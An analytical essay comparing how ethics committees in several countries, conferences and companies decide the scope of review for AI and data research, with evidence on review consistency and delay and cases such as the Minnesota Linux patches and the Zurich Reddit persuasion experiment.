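*Looking before we leap* (2022), a report on AI and data science by the Ada Lovelace Institute, makes the case for a wider scope. The British research institute and its partners reviewed the literature, interviewed eight experts and held workshops with 42 people from universities, companies and other research bodies.

The institute divides the ethical risks of research into three kinds. Ethics committees concentrate on harm to participants, usually leave dishonest or unreliable work to peer reviewers, and rarely consider effects on society. This leaves a large gap in AI, where many studies have no participants in the usual sense. The institute mentions research on recognising the faces of Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim minority in China. The research passed ethics review because it used pictures from the internet and so didn't count as research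 on people.

The Ada Lovelace Institute wants researchers to give the committee a statement of their project's likely good and bad effects on society. Committees would review high-risk projects more than once, for instance when the team collects its data and again before it publishes. They might also look back two or three years later to see whether the harms they feared had occurred. The Institute also wants committees to include social scientists and people whom the technology could affect.

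Workshop participants disagreed over whether a committee should be able to refuse a project because of its effects on society. Some thought research institutions should not decide this, and wanted committees to require the statement without judging its contents. Others expected the statements to reveal a few projects whose risks were plainly too great. The institute lists this as an open question. If committees only require the statement, the team with the typing model has to write a page about employers, but if they can refuse projects, the team could be prevented from ever releasing the model.

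In the chapter *A Framework for Reviewing Dual Use Research*, Simon Kolstoe (2021), a British specialist in research ethics, argues that ethics committees should not judge whether a topic should be studied, because they would be doing so late and without a mandate. A committee reads a detailed protocol, often after a funder has agreed to pay for the work. By then the funder and its scientific advisers have decided that the topic is worth studying. Treaties and laws have ruled out some topics, such as new chemical weapons, and the university should have decided what kinds of research it is willing to host.

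Kolstoe also thinks the uses of a finding are too hard to predict. A committee that tried to predict them for every project would probably never reach a decision, or would have no time left to protect volunteers.

One of his examples is a new radar system that could guide aircraft but also make a weapon deadlier. At a university that has promised to avoid lethal research, the committee should refuse to support the project and tell the university that the project should never have got that far. At a defence laboratory, the committee can't object to the same project just because it is military, but it can object to something specific, such as unacceptable injuries to enemy soldiers. A member who can't accept the laboratory's policy should try to change it through other channels, abstain or resign.

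However, Kolstoe does let a committee consider what strangers might do with the results of a single project. If a study gathers information that could help someone plan a terrorist attack, he thinks the committee may ask the team how it will reduce that risk, and may withhold its support if the answer is poor. The same reasoning would let a committee hold up the typing model until the team had a good answer about how it would reduce the risk from employers. So on the harm of a single project, he is closer to the Ada Lovelace Institute than he first appears. He mainly wants to stop committees from making policy about kinds of research while they review protocols.

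### What each side assumes

The Ada Lovelace Institute assumes that a committee can gain the expertise it lacks through training, new members and outside advisers. Its own evidence suggests this would be expensive. Members are mostly unpaid, many have no technical background in AI, and reviewing projects at several stages could take several times as many hours as a single review. The institute wants funders and universities to pay for that time.

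Kolstoe assumes that people earlier in the chain know more. That is plausible for the science but much less so for misuse. At Stanford, merit reviewers had already picked the proposals that went to the Ethics and Society Review, and the panel still found unmentioned risks in most of the smaller ones. Nobody had asked the merit reviewers to look for those risks, so a committee can't infer from a grant that someone has thought about misuse.

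Kolstoe's argument also depends on an earlier stage of review. He says that in a well-functioning system the ethics committee should never be the only gatekeeper. But some AI projects have no funder, and a university may have no policy on software that detects illness. In much of AI research, the ethics committee would be the only gatekeeper, and it might not see the project at all.

He compares ethics committees to a journal's peer reviewers, who advise while the editor decides. In his account, the committee gives an opinion and the institution gives the final approval. This doesn't describe the United States, where officials can't start a study that an IRB has refused. His account also seems to support a wider scope, because letting a committee comment on misuse is less dangerous if somebody accountable can overrule it. A narrow scope is most needed when the committee's refusal is final.

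Other writers have mostly disagreed with Kolstoe. Andreas Brenneis, a philosopher at the Technical University of Darmstadt, thinks safeguards have to start early in the research because AI is so hard to govern later. In *Assessing dual use risks in AI research* (2025), he gives ethics committees a crucial role in judging dual use and proposes review procedures for AI, modelled on those in medical research. He also recommends checklists, advance registration of studies and self-governance by scientists.

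*A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends making dual use a formal part of the work of both ethics and biosafety committees. To address the shortage of expertise, it proposes adding standard screening questions to application forms and letting local committees send difficult cases to a national panel. This would keep Kolstoe's wider decisions away from local members without relying on a funder to notice the problem first.

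In *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology*, Hanke, Rath and colleagues (2026) argue that someone should weigh a biological AI model's risks and benefits before anyone builds it, which would move the decision earlier, as Kolstoe would like. Most current discussion is about tests and safeguards for models that already exist. They think early review is realistic partly because most developers of these models are academics, who are used to having their plans reviewed. But this would be a new review with its own criteria for which models to examine, so it would fill the gap in Kolstoe's chain and is not evidence that the chain already works.

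### The same four questions for each committee

The table compares what seven kinds of committee are supposed to judge. What they judge in practice can differ. British ethics committees, for example, continued to judge science despite official guidance not to.

| Committee | Harm to society | Feasibility or method | Benefit of the project | Value of the field |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary research ethics committee | Rarely | Method, mainly where it affects volunteers | Yes, against the risk to volunteers | No |
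| Health ethics committee on the WHO's advice | Partly, through impact assessments | Yes, scientific validity | Yes, including social value | No, but may doubt a whole type of tool |
| German committee for security-relevant research | Yes, from misuse | No separate judgement, but may ask for another method | Yes, and the cost of not doing the work | No general "red lines" |
| EU ethics appraisal | Yes for AI, with serious misuse going to security experts | Left to scientific evaluators | Left mainly to scientific evaluators | No, but the law excludes a few topics |
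| Chinese science and technology ethics committee | Yes | Partly: staff, groundwork and facilities | Yes, scientific and social value | No, but some kinds of work need a second review |
| NeurIPS ethics review | Yes, in papers that reviewers flag | Left to technical reviewers | Left to technical reviewers | No |
| Meta's internal research review | Yes | Not among its published criteria | Yes, including contribution to knowledge | Not among its published criteria |

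The committees are most alike in the last column. None has a general power to decide that a field isn't worth pursuing, although several apply such decisions made by others. They differ much more over method and benefit, the two questions on which Jordan's design is hardest to apply.

### Health research: a project needs a point

The World Health Organization (WHO) has gone furthest in telling ordinary ethics committees what to ask about AI. Its advice, *Artificial intelligence-related health research* (September 2026), covers research that uses AI to analyse health data, research that uses AI as a tool (to recruit patients, for example), and research that tests AI products.

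Countries differ a lot in which projects they require a committee to review. In the United States, studies of health records without identifying details are exempt, while India's medical research council requires ethics review for health data sets and for new uses of old records. WHO doesn't settle which projects a committee should see, but one option it describes is to sort them into four levels of risk, as the EU's AI Act does for products, and give full review to the top two. It adds that even a project with little or no risk may need a quick check that it is sound and has social value, since bad work wastes money and can mislead other researchers.

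An IRB weighs benefit against risk, so a study with almost no risk needs very little benefit to pass. Under WHO's suggestion, a committee could still reject a harmless study if it had no benefit.

WHO is demanding about value because it thinks people have overstated what AI can do in medicine, and it cites screening tools from the COVID-19 pandemic that critics called junk. It also wants committees to consider whether a hospital system could use the product. A tool that reads scans correctly may still help nobody if the clinic lacks reliable internet or can't treat the disease the tool finds. A health ministry may also waste money on a tool that a better version replaces within a year.

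Some of these doubts apply to a whole class of products. WHO suggests that a committee might ask whether the tendency of large language models to invent facts is acceptable at all in the research it is reviewing. A committee that always answered no would in effect close a field at its hospital without discussing the field's value. Asking for the particular model's measured error rate would be safer, because error rates differ widely between models and change quickly.

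WHO follows the international CIOMS guidelines in treating scientifically unsound research on people as unethical. Its example is a model for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, that a large American supplier of electronic health records developed on its own data. Independent researchers later found that the model missed two-thirds of patients with sepsis, even though it raised an alarm for nearly one in five hospital patients. The company disputes this finding. If 60 of 1,000 patients had sepsis, a model like that would catch about 20 of them and raise alarms for nearly 200 people. About nine in ten alarms would be false, and staff would learn to ignore them.

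WHO thinks committees may want further evidence, such as a small proof-of-concept study, before they approve a trial of a model that has only scored well on old data. Even a correct prediction may not help patients. In one randomised trial, a model detected sepsis three hours earlier but did not reduce deaths or shorten hospital stays.

WHO's account of a real review shows how much a committee can leave out. Researchers planned to record the voices of 25 patients aged 13 to 18 from a psychiatric clinic and give the anonymous recordings to a company to analyze for signs of depression. The ethics committee discussed who would own the resulting tool, what would happen to the recordings, and whether the company could use the results freely. WHO lists other points the committee could have raised, including the evidence for the hypothesis, the size of the sample and whether the results would apply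 to anyone else. WHO could also have listed the lack of a healthy comparison group in the study as described, since all 25 teenagers already had a diagnosis.

Neither list includes the possibility that a school or an employer might use the finished tool on people who hadn't agreed to it. The closest item is the committee's question about limits on the company. This project is nearly the same as the typing project, but with voices instead of keystrokes. Both the committee and WHO's experts concentrated on the patients, the data and the science.

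Another committee looked further ahead. A team planned to use DNA and scans from 400 dead people to build a model that reconstructs a face from a DNA sample, mainly for forensic work. The committee asked about the model's potential future uses and about plans to sell it. These open questions gave the team a chance to describe who else might want such a model, though asking them is not the same as judging harm.

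WHO seems undecided about how far committees should consider a project's broader impact. It suggests that they could require assessments of a project's effects on equity and the environment, but elsewhere says that they may be less well placed than policy-makers to deal with such effects. WHO doesn't spell out how to reconcile these positions, but a committee could collect the assessments, act on the dangers that one research team can reduce, and pass the rest to a ministry.

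### Germany: a separate committee for misuse

Germany mostly assigns the review of potential misuse to separate committees. The DFG, Germany's main research funder, and the Leopoldina, its national academy of sciences, set up a joint committee in 2015 to develop this system. At the end of 2025, the country had more than 120 committees or similar bodies for the ethics of security-relevant research, and they advised over 300 institutions. Their common guide is the DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*.

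The separation isn't complete, because at about a third of the institutions an ordinary medical ethics committee does this work. So Germany has tried both the arrangement that Kolstoe opposes and a specialised committee, under the same guide.

Research is security-relevant in Germany if its results could be misused to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. It becomes "of concern" if the damage could be considerable and the misuse could follow immediately, meaning without substantial further steps. Committees are to consider what skills, equipment and time a misuser would need. The German test is similar to the American test of minor modification, but it isn't limited to biology. The guide mentions social science that could make disinformation more effective, and legal scholarship that could help justify human rights abuses. The typing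 model would easily meet the German test, because an employer could run it as it is.

The DFG and Leopoldina guide has the committee work through these points, among others:

- what the researchers, their partners and their funders want to achieve
- how likely the results are to spread and lead directly to misuse
- whether the project adds to the risk, or similar results are already public
- how much damage misuse could do, and whether countermeasures exist
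- what harm could follow from not doing the research
- whether conditions or a different way of publishing would reduce the risk enough
- whether to review the project again at a later stage

The third point is marginal risk, which Navaie's template for restricting findings left out. The fifth is rare among review committees, and it changes how a refusal looks. With the earlier figures, the typing model had a one in five chance of working and would then bring earlier treatment to 100 patients whom no other test would reach. Its expected harm was ten lost jobs. Refusing the project would therefore save ten people's jobs on average, but it would also delay treatment for:

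0.2 × 100 = 20 patients

A committee that considers only harm will miss the second number. The German guide requires committees to look for it, but gives no rule for weighing a job against a delayed treatment.

The guide has no separate entry for feasibility. In the final assessment, the committee considers whether the work *can* produce something that people would very probably misuse. Read literally, this question assumes that the work will succeed. A committee could account for the chance of failure when it estimates how likely misuse is, but the guide doesn't include this step. The later review helps because the team will know more by then about what works.

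DFG and Leopoldina reject universal ethical criteria or "red lines" and want every project judged on its own facts. But their guide also includes the question of whether a project's aims fit the values of the German constitution and the institution's own principles. If a university has committed itself to purely civilian research, as many German universities have, its committee will apply that decision to a military project. In that case someone other than the committee has judged the field, as in Kolstoe's radar example.

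The committee at Heinrich Heine University Düsseldorf advises the university's leadership on fundamental questions of research ethics as well as on individual projects (HHU, 2024). Members who object to a whole kind of research can therefore raise this with the leadership without having to contest one team's proposal. The rules exclude questions already settled by law, such as export control, from the committee's ethical assessment.

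Politicians increasingly want German universities to consider foreign influence, spying and the loss of national technology, which puts pressure on the universities' committees to widen their scope. The DFG and Leopoldina warn in their guide that this often takes knowledge of security policy or of particular countries that many committees don't have. The DFG also says in an activity report that the committees must not be overloaded with new tasks. This limit is sensible, because a philosopher and a chemist who can discuss whether a result is dangerous can't investigate a foreign laboratory's links to the military.

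### The European Union: divide the work

The European Union divides the four questions among several groups of experts. Under Horizon Europe, its research programme for 2021 to 2027, scientific evaluators first score a proposal for excellence, impact and the quality of its plan. These criteria cover method and feasibility, and most of the project's benefit. Independent ethics experts then examine the proposals in line for funding.

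Applicants begin with a self-assessment. The AI section of the European Commission's 2021 guide to it covers discrimination, the system's influence on human decisions, and use in weapons. It also covers harm that the AI could do to society or the environment through its intended use or other plausible uses. Examples include mass surveillance and damage to democracy. The typing team would have to declare the employer's secret screening in this section, even if the team recruited no volunteers.

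A separate security self-assessment covers misuse for crime or terrorism, and security specialists can examine proposals that raise serious concerns. An ethics expert therefore doesn't have to estimate whether a terrorist could build something from the results. The drawback is that somebody has to decide which assessment covers each danger. An employer who misuses the results isn't a terrorist and might not even be breaking the law, so a team that considered misuse only in the security self-assessment could miss that danger.

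The ethics experts can attach requirements to a grant, which bind the researchers by contract. The Commission can check on a project while it runs, and must reject or end one that proves ethically unacceptable. Legislators have decided a few questions about whole fields themselves. For example, the Horizon Europe regulation bars funding for human reproductive cloning, so the ethics experts never have to discuss whether cloning would be worthwhile.

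The Brussels arrangement comes closest to making Jordan's exclusions workable. The ethics experts don't need to judge feasibility because other experts have already assessed it for the same proposal, in the same procedure. A university committee that copied the exclusions without the other experts would have to guess whether a project was feasible. Even in Brussels, though, the ethics experts have a score for method rather than a probability of success.

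### China: value as a requirement

China's Measures for Science and Technology Ethics Review, in force since December 2023, require the judgement of value that Jordan's design leaves unclear. A committee must check that a project has scientific and social value, that achieving its goals would help human well-being and sustainable development, and that its balance of risks and benefits is reasonable.

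The measures cover research on people and animals, as well as other research that could create ethical risks for health, the environment or public order. Organisations that work on AI must set up a committee if their research touches ethically sensitive areas. For projects with data and algorithms, the committee looks at security, fairness, transparency, reliability and whether people can control the system. It also checks that the staff are qualified and that the groundwork and facilities are adequate. This partly tests feasibility, because it would identify a team that lacks the means to do the work, but a capable team could still pass with an idea that can't work.

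A Chinese committee can therefore refuse a project that a German one would have no reason to discuss. If the phone keyboard that guesses its user's mood for advertisers were completely safe, it wouldn't need a German committee's approval, because benefit matters there only when there is a danger to weigh it against. In China, if the measures covered the project, the committee would have to decide whether it had any social value. That term is vague enough that members might treat the question as a formality, since almost any applicant can write a sentence about well-being, or use it to turn down work that officials dislike.

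Some kinds of work need a second review by outside experts arranged by the authorities. The 2023 list has seven entries, and three of them concern AI or its close relatives:

- systems that join people and machines and strongly affect behaviour, emotions or health
- algorithms that can mobilise public opinion or guide social attitudes
- highly autonomous decision systems for situations with risks to safety or health

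The list marks whole classes of research for extra scrutiny without condemning them. Algorithms that shape public opinion get the same extra scrutiny as those that could injure someone, which shows what the government worries about.

In August 2025 the industry ministry published draft measures specifically for AI. They would let regional or specialist centres review projects at an organisation's request. This could help small companies that have no committee of their own. A centre that reviews many AI projects might also judge them more consistently than a hospital committee that reviews two a year.

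### A conference that reviews finished work

Machine-learning conferences review research after it is done. In 2020 NeurIPS, one of the largest, began requiring each paper to include a statement of its broader impact, including its risks. Some researchers objected that this would become a formality. The next year, according to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the conference replaced the compulsory statement with ethical questions in a checklist.

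NeurIPS also has ethics reviewers. The technical reviewers judge whether a paper is correct and important, and can flag it if they see an ethical problem. Ethics reviewers with relevant expertise then comment on it, and the conference's chairs decide what to do. The chairs can ask for changes and, in rare cases, reject the paper on ethical grounds.

By the time a paper reaches conference review, the researchers have already built the model and measured how well it works, so feasibility, the first term in the formula for expected harm, is close to known. This makes the project easier to judge, but the conference has little influence over it. If the conference refuses to publish the paper, the researchers can still put it online the same day, along with the model. The conference's main power is over reputations and careers, which may change the next project more than the one under review.

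Flagging is also a weak point. A reviewer who works on similar models may see nothing unusual in another one, just as the makers of the drug-toxicity model overlooked its dangers. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include companies and universities, has recommended a separate risk review by people from several disciplines. If that panel reviewed its own sample of papers as well as the flagged ones, it would find out how many risky papers the technical reviewers miss.

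### Inside a company

Companies can set a committee's scope however they like. The best-known example is Facebook, now Meta, which altered what some users saw in their news feeds to learn whether it changed the mood of their own posts. Cornell University took part in the study, but according to WHO, its ethics committee decided that no review was necessary because the experiment was already over and the university's researcher had only analysed existing data. Facebook said it had carried out an internal review, and after a public outcry in 2014 it announced a more thorough one.

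Meta's staff later described the new process in a law journal. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, the company says it considers what a study adds to public knowledge, whether it could bring wider benefits, and what it implies for society. On paper, this is broader than an IRB's scope because it includes long-term benefits and harms. But the description comes from the people who run the process, and outsiders can't check it against published decisions.

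Other companies described similar practices to the institute. One separately reviews AI projects without human subjects for their wider impact and their fit with the company's public commitments. At another, a committee of engineers, researchers, lawyers and operations staff advises on entire research programmes as well as single projects. Advising on programmes is closer to judging a field than anything the university committees in this comparison do, and it makes sense for a company because it has to decide what to work on anyway.

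None of the company committees that the institute spoke to had a lay member or an outside expert. Companies worry about trade secrets, and the confidentiality agreements they use can put off people from charities or minority groups. Still, one committee consulted more than 25 experts on a biomedical project. A committee with a wide scope but no outside members may use that scope to protect the company. In 2020 Google told researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before publishing on sensitive topics, such as the analysis of faces or the classification of people by race. In at least three reported cases, reviewers told authors to use a more positive tone or remove references to Google's products.

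Companies have also been readier than universities to rule out whole areas. University staff told the Ada Lovelace Institute that they avoided such "red lines" because these might conflict with academic openness. After employees protested against a military contract, Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons. It removed that promise from its principles in February 2025 without needing approval from an outside committee.

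## Evidence on the costs of narrow and wide scopes

No study has randomly assigned committees to a narrow or wide scope, so nobody knows how much harm either prevents. Researchers have mostly measured how often committees agree and how long they take.

Even this evidence is thin. *Aligning clinical research ethics with community-engaged and participatory research* cites a 2011 review that found only 43 empirical studies of IRBs at US academic institutions. Varga (2013), in *Critical Analysis of Assessment Studies of the Animal Ethics Review Process*, found 19 papers on animal committees and concluded that we know almost nothing about how well they protect animals. APS Observer's *The IRB Review System* argues that counting the problems a committee finds doesn't show how well it protects people, because a long list of corrections may have made nobody safer.

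Measuring harm directly would take a huge trial. Suppose 1% of projects cause serious harm under a narrow scope and a wide scope would halve that. Researchers would need to follow about 4,700 projects in each group for years to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A trial of how consistently committees decide would be much cheaper. Twenty committees could review the same 30 proposals, with ten judging only harm and ten also weighing benefit.

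### Second opinions on animal research

The best-known test of consistency between review committees comes from animal research. For *Reliability of protocol reviews for animal research*, Plous and Herzog (2001) recruited a random sample of 50 US animal committees. Each committee submitted the three animal behaviour protocols it had reviewed most recently, and another committee in the sample reviewed them again. *Consistency of judgements on animal research protocols* lists the four possible verdicts: approve as written, approve with conditions, defer for more information, or reject.

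The two sets of verdicts agreed no more often than they would have by chance, regardless of how severe the procedures were. When one committee disapproved of a protocol, the other had usually approved it.

Agreement at the level of chance can still be quite frequent. If two committees each approved 80% of protocols at random, they would reach the same verdict in 68% of cases:

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

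The second committees also tended to be harsher, although this didn't fully explain the result. *The institutional review board is an impediment to human research* interprets the gap as favouritism towards local researchers. That is possible, but local members may also have understood the work better, and a committee can more easily be strict when its verdict has no consequences.

Reviewers judged that 61% of the protocols were hard to understand, badly designed or unconvincing about why they needed the animals. They found about 35% mostly or entirely incomprehensible. Narrowing a committee's questions won't help much if its members can't tell what the researchers plan to do.

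Reviewers also rated separate aspects of each protocol. According to Varga, they disagreed significantly about every aspect except the animals' expected pain, the only one with detailed criteria. An earlier experiment by Rebecca Dresser had a similar result. In 1989 she sent four invented protocols to 32 US committees, which generally agreed on the need to reduce pain and distress but agreed less about whether the research justified using animals at all.

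This is the best evidence that a narrower question would help. But the pain rating was both narrow and well defined, and we can't tell from the study which made the difference. In a workshop that Varga also describes, people's scores varied widely for harm to animals as well as for benefits. An AI committee that stopped discussing benefit would have one less thing to disagree about. But its members would probably still disagree about harm unless their criteria were as concrete as those for pain, and Jordan's risk groups aren't that concrete.

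### One study, many boards

Institutional review boards already have a narrow scope, since they are supposed to ignore the long-range effects of research. If a narrow scope were enough to produce agreement, different boards would treat the same study similarly.

*Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006) describes an unplanned test of how review boards differ. Lee Green, Julie Lowery and colleagues took one observational study to 43 clinics run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. They had designed it to qualify for expedited review by a single board member, but most boards required a full review, one exempted the study from review, and one rejected it as too risky. Twelve boards asked for changes that would have increased the risk to participants, and two of them insisted on those changes.

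Smaller studies show the same pattern. *Clinical Research in Vulnerable Populations* cites a genetic study of cystic fibrosis that went to 31 US boards. *Variations in Institutional Review Board Approval* (Patel, Stevens and Puga, 2013) followed a study of hospital improvement through 14 boards. *Medical students as human subjects in educational research* reports on an online teaching trial at seven medical schools. The last column of the table gives the chance that two boards picked at random treated the study differently.

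| Study | Boards | Full review | Expedited | Exempt | Rejected | Chance of different treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans' clinics | 43 | 31 | 10 | 1 | 1 | 44% |
| Cystic fibrosis | 31 | 24 | 7 | 0 | 0 | 36% |
| Hospital improvement | 14 | 2 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 26% |
| Online teaching | 7 | 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 67% |

These boards disagreed about how risky a study was and what kind of consent it needed, both of which are well within a narrow scope. For example, 11 of the 14 boards in the hospital study required documented consent, and one medical school wanted students to consent on paper as well as online. The disagreements were mostly about the type of review, though, and only one board in the table refused a study outright. So a narrow scope may still prevent some inconsistent refusals, but it doesn't make reviewers agree about risk.

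### Mission creep

The main criticism of wide scopes in the United States is that IRBs have taken on too much. C. K. Gunsalus and colleagues called this "mission creep" in *The Illinois White Paper* (2007). They argued that unclear definitions and fear of being sued or shut down by the federal government had pushed boards into reviewing more kinds of work and demanding more paperwork, which left less time for difficult ethical questions. They wanted boards to concentrate on the riskiest research and to review low-risk work in the social sciences and humanities less or not at all.

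This complaint is mostly about which projects boards review and how. It supports Jordan's worry about rigid bureaucracy better than it supports her list of excluded questions. A board could stop reviewing oral history and still ask what a company might do with a face-recognition model.

The staff of the veterans' clinics study spent about 4,680 hours on ethics review over 19 months, more than two years of full-time work for one person. The median time to approval was 286 days per site. About three-quarters of the sites sent the application back at least once, but only 12% wanted a change to the procedures or substance of the study. Most of the corrections were to the wording of the consent form.

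Other studies report shorter delays that vary just as much. *Variation in local institutional review board evaluations* reports that approval for a patient-safety study at five hospitals took between six weeks and six months. *IRB challenges in multisite studies* cites a national study that was delayed by an estimated six to eight months. Committees don't always cause the delay. In the hospital study that Patel and colleagues followed, the boards took an average of 14 days to approve the project, but the local researchers had taken 45 days to submit it.

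Only one of these sources comes close to measuring how much an additional question delays a review. *Systems approach to assessing and improving local human research Institutional Review Board* compared committees that were reviewing large commercial drug trials. One took a median of 53 days, significantly longer than the others, because it was repeating the scientific review. The US Food and Drug Administration had already examined these trials extensively, and the committee couldn't change the protocols. After the chairs of the slowest committees received more training and figures on their performance, those committees' median times matched the others'.

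That is good evidence against repeating somebody else's work. It is less relevant to a question that nobody else has answered, such as whether employers could misuse the typing model. There was also no comparison group, so the slow committee might have sped up without the training.

A committee's speed may depend more on its management than on its scope. *A multisite study of performance drivers among institutional review boards* covered 807 protocols and 15 boards. The three slowest had a median review time of 57 days, compared with 28.5 for the other 12, although all 15 worked under the same federal rules. Boards' speed also depended on how often they met. If proposals arrive at random, they wait about 15 days for the next meeting of a monthly committee but only three or four days for a weekly one. A committee with a wider scope could therefore be faster than one with a narrower scope if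 it met more often.

A narrow scope can also leave a gap between reviewers. *How animal ethics committees make decisions* covers *Mission Creep or Mission Lapse?*, an interview study with 45 members of US animal committees and IRBs. It found that different bodies sometimes judged a study's scientific validity and its balance of harm and benefit without communicating. In another study, some committee members said they had been told to ignore social value and concentrate on reducing harm. Ignoring social value saves time, but it's only safe if somebody else has considered it.

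### More hazards, fewer full reviews

NIH's draft biosafety policy of August 2026 is meant to cover more hazards without creating more work. At any institution that receives NIH funding, the wider scope would also apply to projects NIH does not fund.

The low-risk classes that a single member could approve include, according to NIH, research with well-understood cell lines and with unmodified agents in Risk Group 2, such as salmonella. Suppose a committee now gives 100 projects a year a full review, and each takes ten hours of members' time, or 1,000 hours in total. The new policy adds 50 projects, but lets one member approve 90 of the 150 in an hour each:

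60 × 10 + 90 × 1 = 690 hours

The committee would cover 50% more projects in about two-thirds of the time. The saving depends on the classes actually being low-risk, because a single reviewer's mistake is harder to catch.

Under the draft, institutions would no longer have to report minor accidents to NIH, such as a bite from an animal at one of the two lowest containment levels. But they would have to post all incident reports on a public website and use a standard template for committee minutes. Publishing these records could help researchers study how committees decide, which is difficult when each institution keeps its own files.

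The draft also narrows the harm question by covering only research that poses a known or potential risk to human health. Research on a plant disease that can't infect people would fall outside it, even if the disease could escape and ruin farmers. NIH asked for comments on inadvertent gaps in oversight, and this looks like one, unless agricultural regulators cover the same work.

An AI committee could copy the general approach by reviewing many projects briefly and a few in depth, though its low-risk classes would have to be much cruder at first.

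### Faulty patches for Linux

Evidence of what a committee missed comes from particular cases, because records of delay can't show it. Two famous cases are less straightforward than they first appear.

In August 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota used false names to email a few deliberately faulty patches to the developers of the Linux kernel, the core of an operating system that runs most of the world's servers and phones. They wanted to learn whether someone could sneak security flaws into open-source software. They said they told the developers about each flaw before anyone could add it to the kernel.

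The researchers hadn't thought of this as research on people, so they didn't apply to the university's IRB beforehand. After complaints, they asked the board, which decided that the work was not human research and gave them a letter of exemption.

In April 2021 a student from the same group sent the developers more poor patches. The group said these belonged to a different project, but Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior Linux developer, no longer trusted the university and banned its contributions. Developers then rechecked more than 400 of the university's earlier patches, which would have taken more than 200 hours at half an hour per patch. Most of the patches were fine, and no flaw from the experiment had entered the kernel. The researchers apologised and withdrew their paper.

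The board may have answered even its narrow question incorrectly. The researchers regarded the patching process as their subject, but they had emailed people under false names and observed how they responded, which looks a lot like research on people. If the board had treated the study as research on people, it would have considered the deception and the developers' wasted time. It still might not have considered the risk to Linux users, because they weren't subjects of the study. A committee with a wider scope could have asked the team to get permission from the project's leaders first, without telling the individual reviewers.

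### Chatbots on Reddit

The University of Zurich's ethics committee noticed much more. In April 2024, it assessed researchers' plans to test how well AI could change people's minds on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where users invite others to argue against their opinions. According to the university, the committee called the study exceptionally challenging and told the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and follow the platform's rules, though its advice wasn't binding.

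Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers posted more than 1,700 undisclosed AI-written comments on the forum, which banned such comments. Some accounts posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor, and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the researchers first used another model to infer the recipient's age, gender, ethnicity and politics from old posts. The moderators later said that the researchers had added this personal targeting without consulting the committee again.

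When the moderators made the experiment public in April 2025, users were furious and Reddit threatened legal action. The university formally warned the lead researcher and promised stricter review. It had first told the moderators that the risks were minimal and the findings too important to suppress, but the researchers decided not to publish them.

The committee had raised the two points that caused most of the anger, the lack of disclosure and the broken rules. But it had no power to insist on them and no way to find out that the plan had changed. A wider scope would not have fixed either problem. However, none of the committee's three pieces of advice addressed whether a political campaign could copy the method.

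The clearest example of a review that answered a narrow question correctly is the IRB's approval of the Stanford study on faces and sexual orientation. We can't estimate from these cases how often narrow reviews miss serious harm, because we know about the cases through public protest and nobody has counted the projects for which a narrow review was enough.

### Can reviewers handle AI?

A wide scope is useful only if reviewers can answer the extra questions. The US Department of Veterans Affairs tried to help them by adding questions about AI to its IRB forms. *Informing the ethical review of human subjects research utilizing artificial intelligence* (Makridis, Boese and colleagues, 2023) describes a pilot in four places, including Kansas City and Tampa.

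The form has eight main questions. Researchers explain, among other things, whether the training data represent the people the tool is for, how they will limit bias and protect privacy, whether volunteers know about the AI, and how much humans oversee its decisions. These questions would be useful for the typing study, but none of them is about strangers misusing the finished tool, so the employer's secret screening could easily go unmentioned.

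The paper's main example is a blood test for lung cancer. The sponsor and the project both had "AI" in their names, but the protocol didn't make clear whether the test used machine learning. A board sent the AI questions to the sponsor and, after several rounds of correspondence, learned that the company had no AI product. The sponsor withdrew the study from that site and tried another, where the study also closed.

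Makridis and colleagues count this as a success, and the questions did expose a vague proposal. But the study involved no AI, so the questions can't have prevented harm from AI. At Kansas City, boards used the questions for four of seven AI studies, and one reviewer said that before the pilot they hadn't looked at projects from an AI perspective. The paper also reports that the questions made review faster, but its only evidence is favourable comments from staff, with no review times or comparison group. The department's own AI institute funded the work and employed most of its authors.

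A study from Australia is more positive about ordinary committees. Knight, Shibani and Vincent (2024), in *Ethical AI governance*, searched the ethics applications at the University of Technology Sydney, which was receiving 600 to 700 a year. They obtained 11 relevant applications and interviewed five of the researchers behind them. The researchers generally thought the process was rigorous and made them stop and think. One described removing people from a set of images before the research team received it.

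Knight and colleagues conclude that existing committees can support ethical AI research and that universities should build on them instead of creating new bodies. That seems reasonable for consent and privacy, but their interviews are evidence against it for harm to society. One researcher thought the process didn't reflect what AI might mean "for the whole of society", and others were unsure how to deal with effects that appear after a study ends.

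The sample also weakens the conclusion. Only two of the five were clearly building AI tools, while at least three were studying how people or organisations use AI. All five had chosen to be interviewed and had applied to a committee. Nobody tested whether the committees had missed anything. Knight and colleagues mention a separate survey of US boards, with respondents from 63 institutions, that found mixed views on whether boards could assess data and AI projects.

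Neither study measured reviewers' ability to predict misuse. Stanford's panel was good at noticing risks, but noticing a risk is easier than estimating it. One way to test reviewers' estimates would be to give them old proposals without revealing the outcomes, then compare their predictions with what happened.

### Who pays for each mistake

Researchers notice when a committee delays them and can count the days, whereas the job applicants in the typing example would have nothing comparable to count. The published evidence therefore probably overstates the drawbacks of a wide scope relative to those of a narrow one.

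| Scope | More likely error | Who mainly bears it |
|---|---|---|
| Few kinds of project | A harmful project never reaches the committee | People who use or encounter the results |
| Many kinds of project | Low-risk work waits for a review it doesn't need | Researchers, and people who would have benefited sooner |
| Harm to participants only | The committee approves a project without considering outsiders | Strangers, who often can't trace the harm |
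| All harm, but no benefit | The committee refuses a project that would do more good than harm | People the project would have helped |
| Harm, method, benefit and field | The committee repeats others' work or refuses a project over members' tastes | Researchers in unpopular fields, and people their work would have helped |
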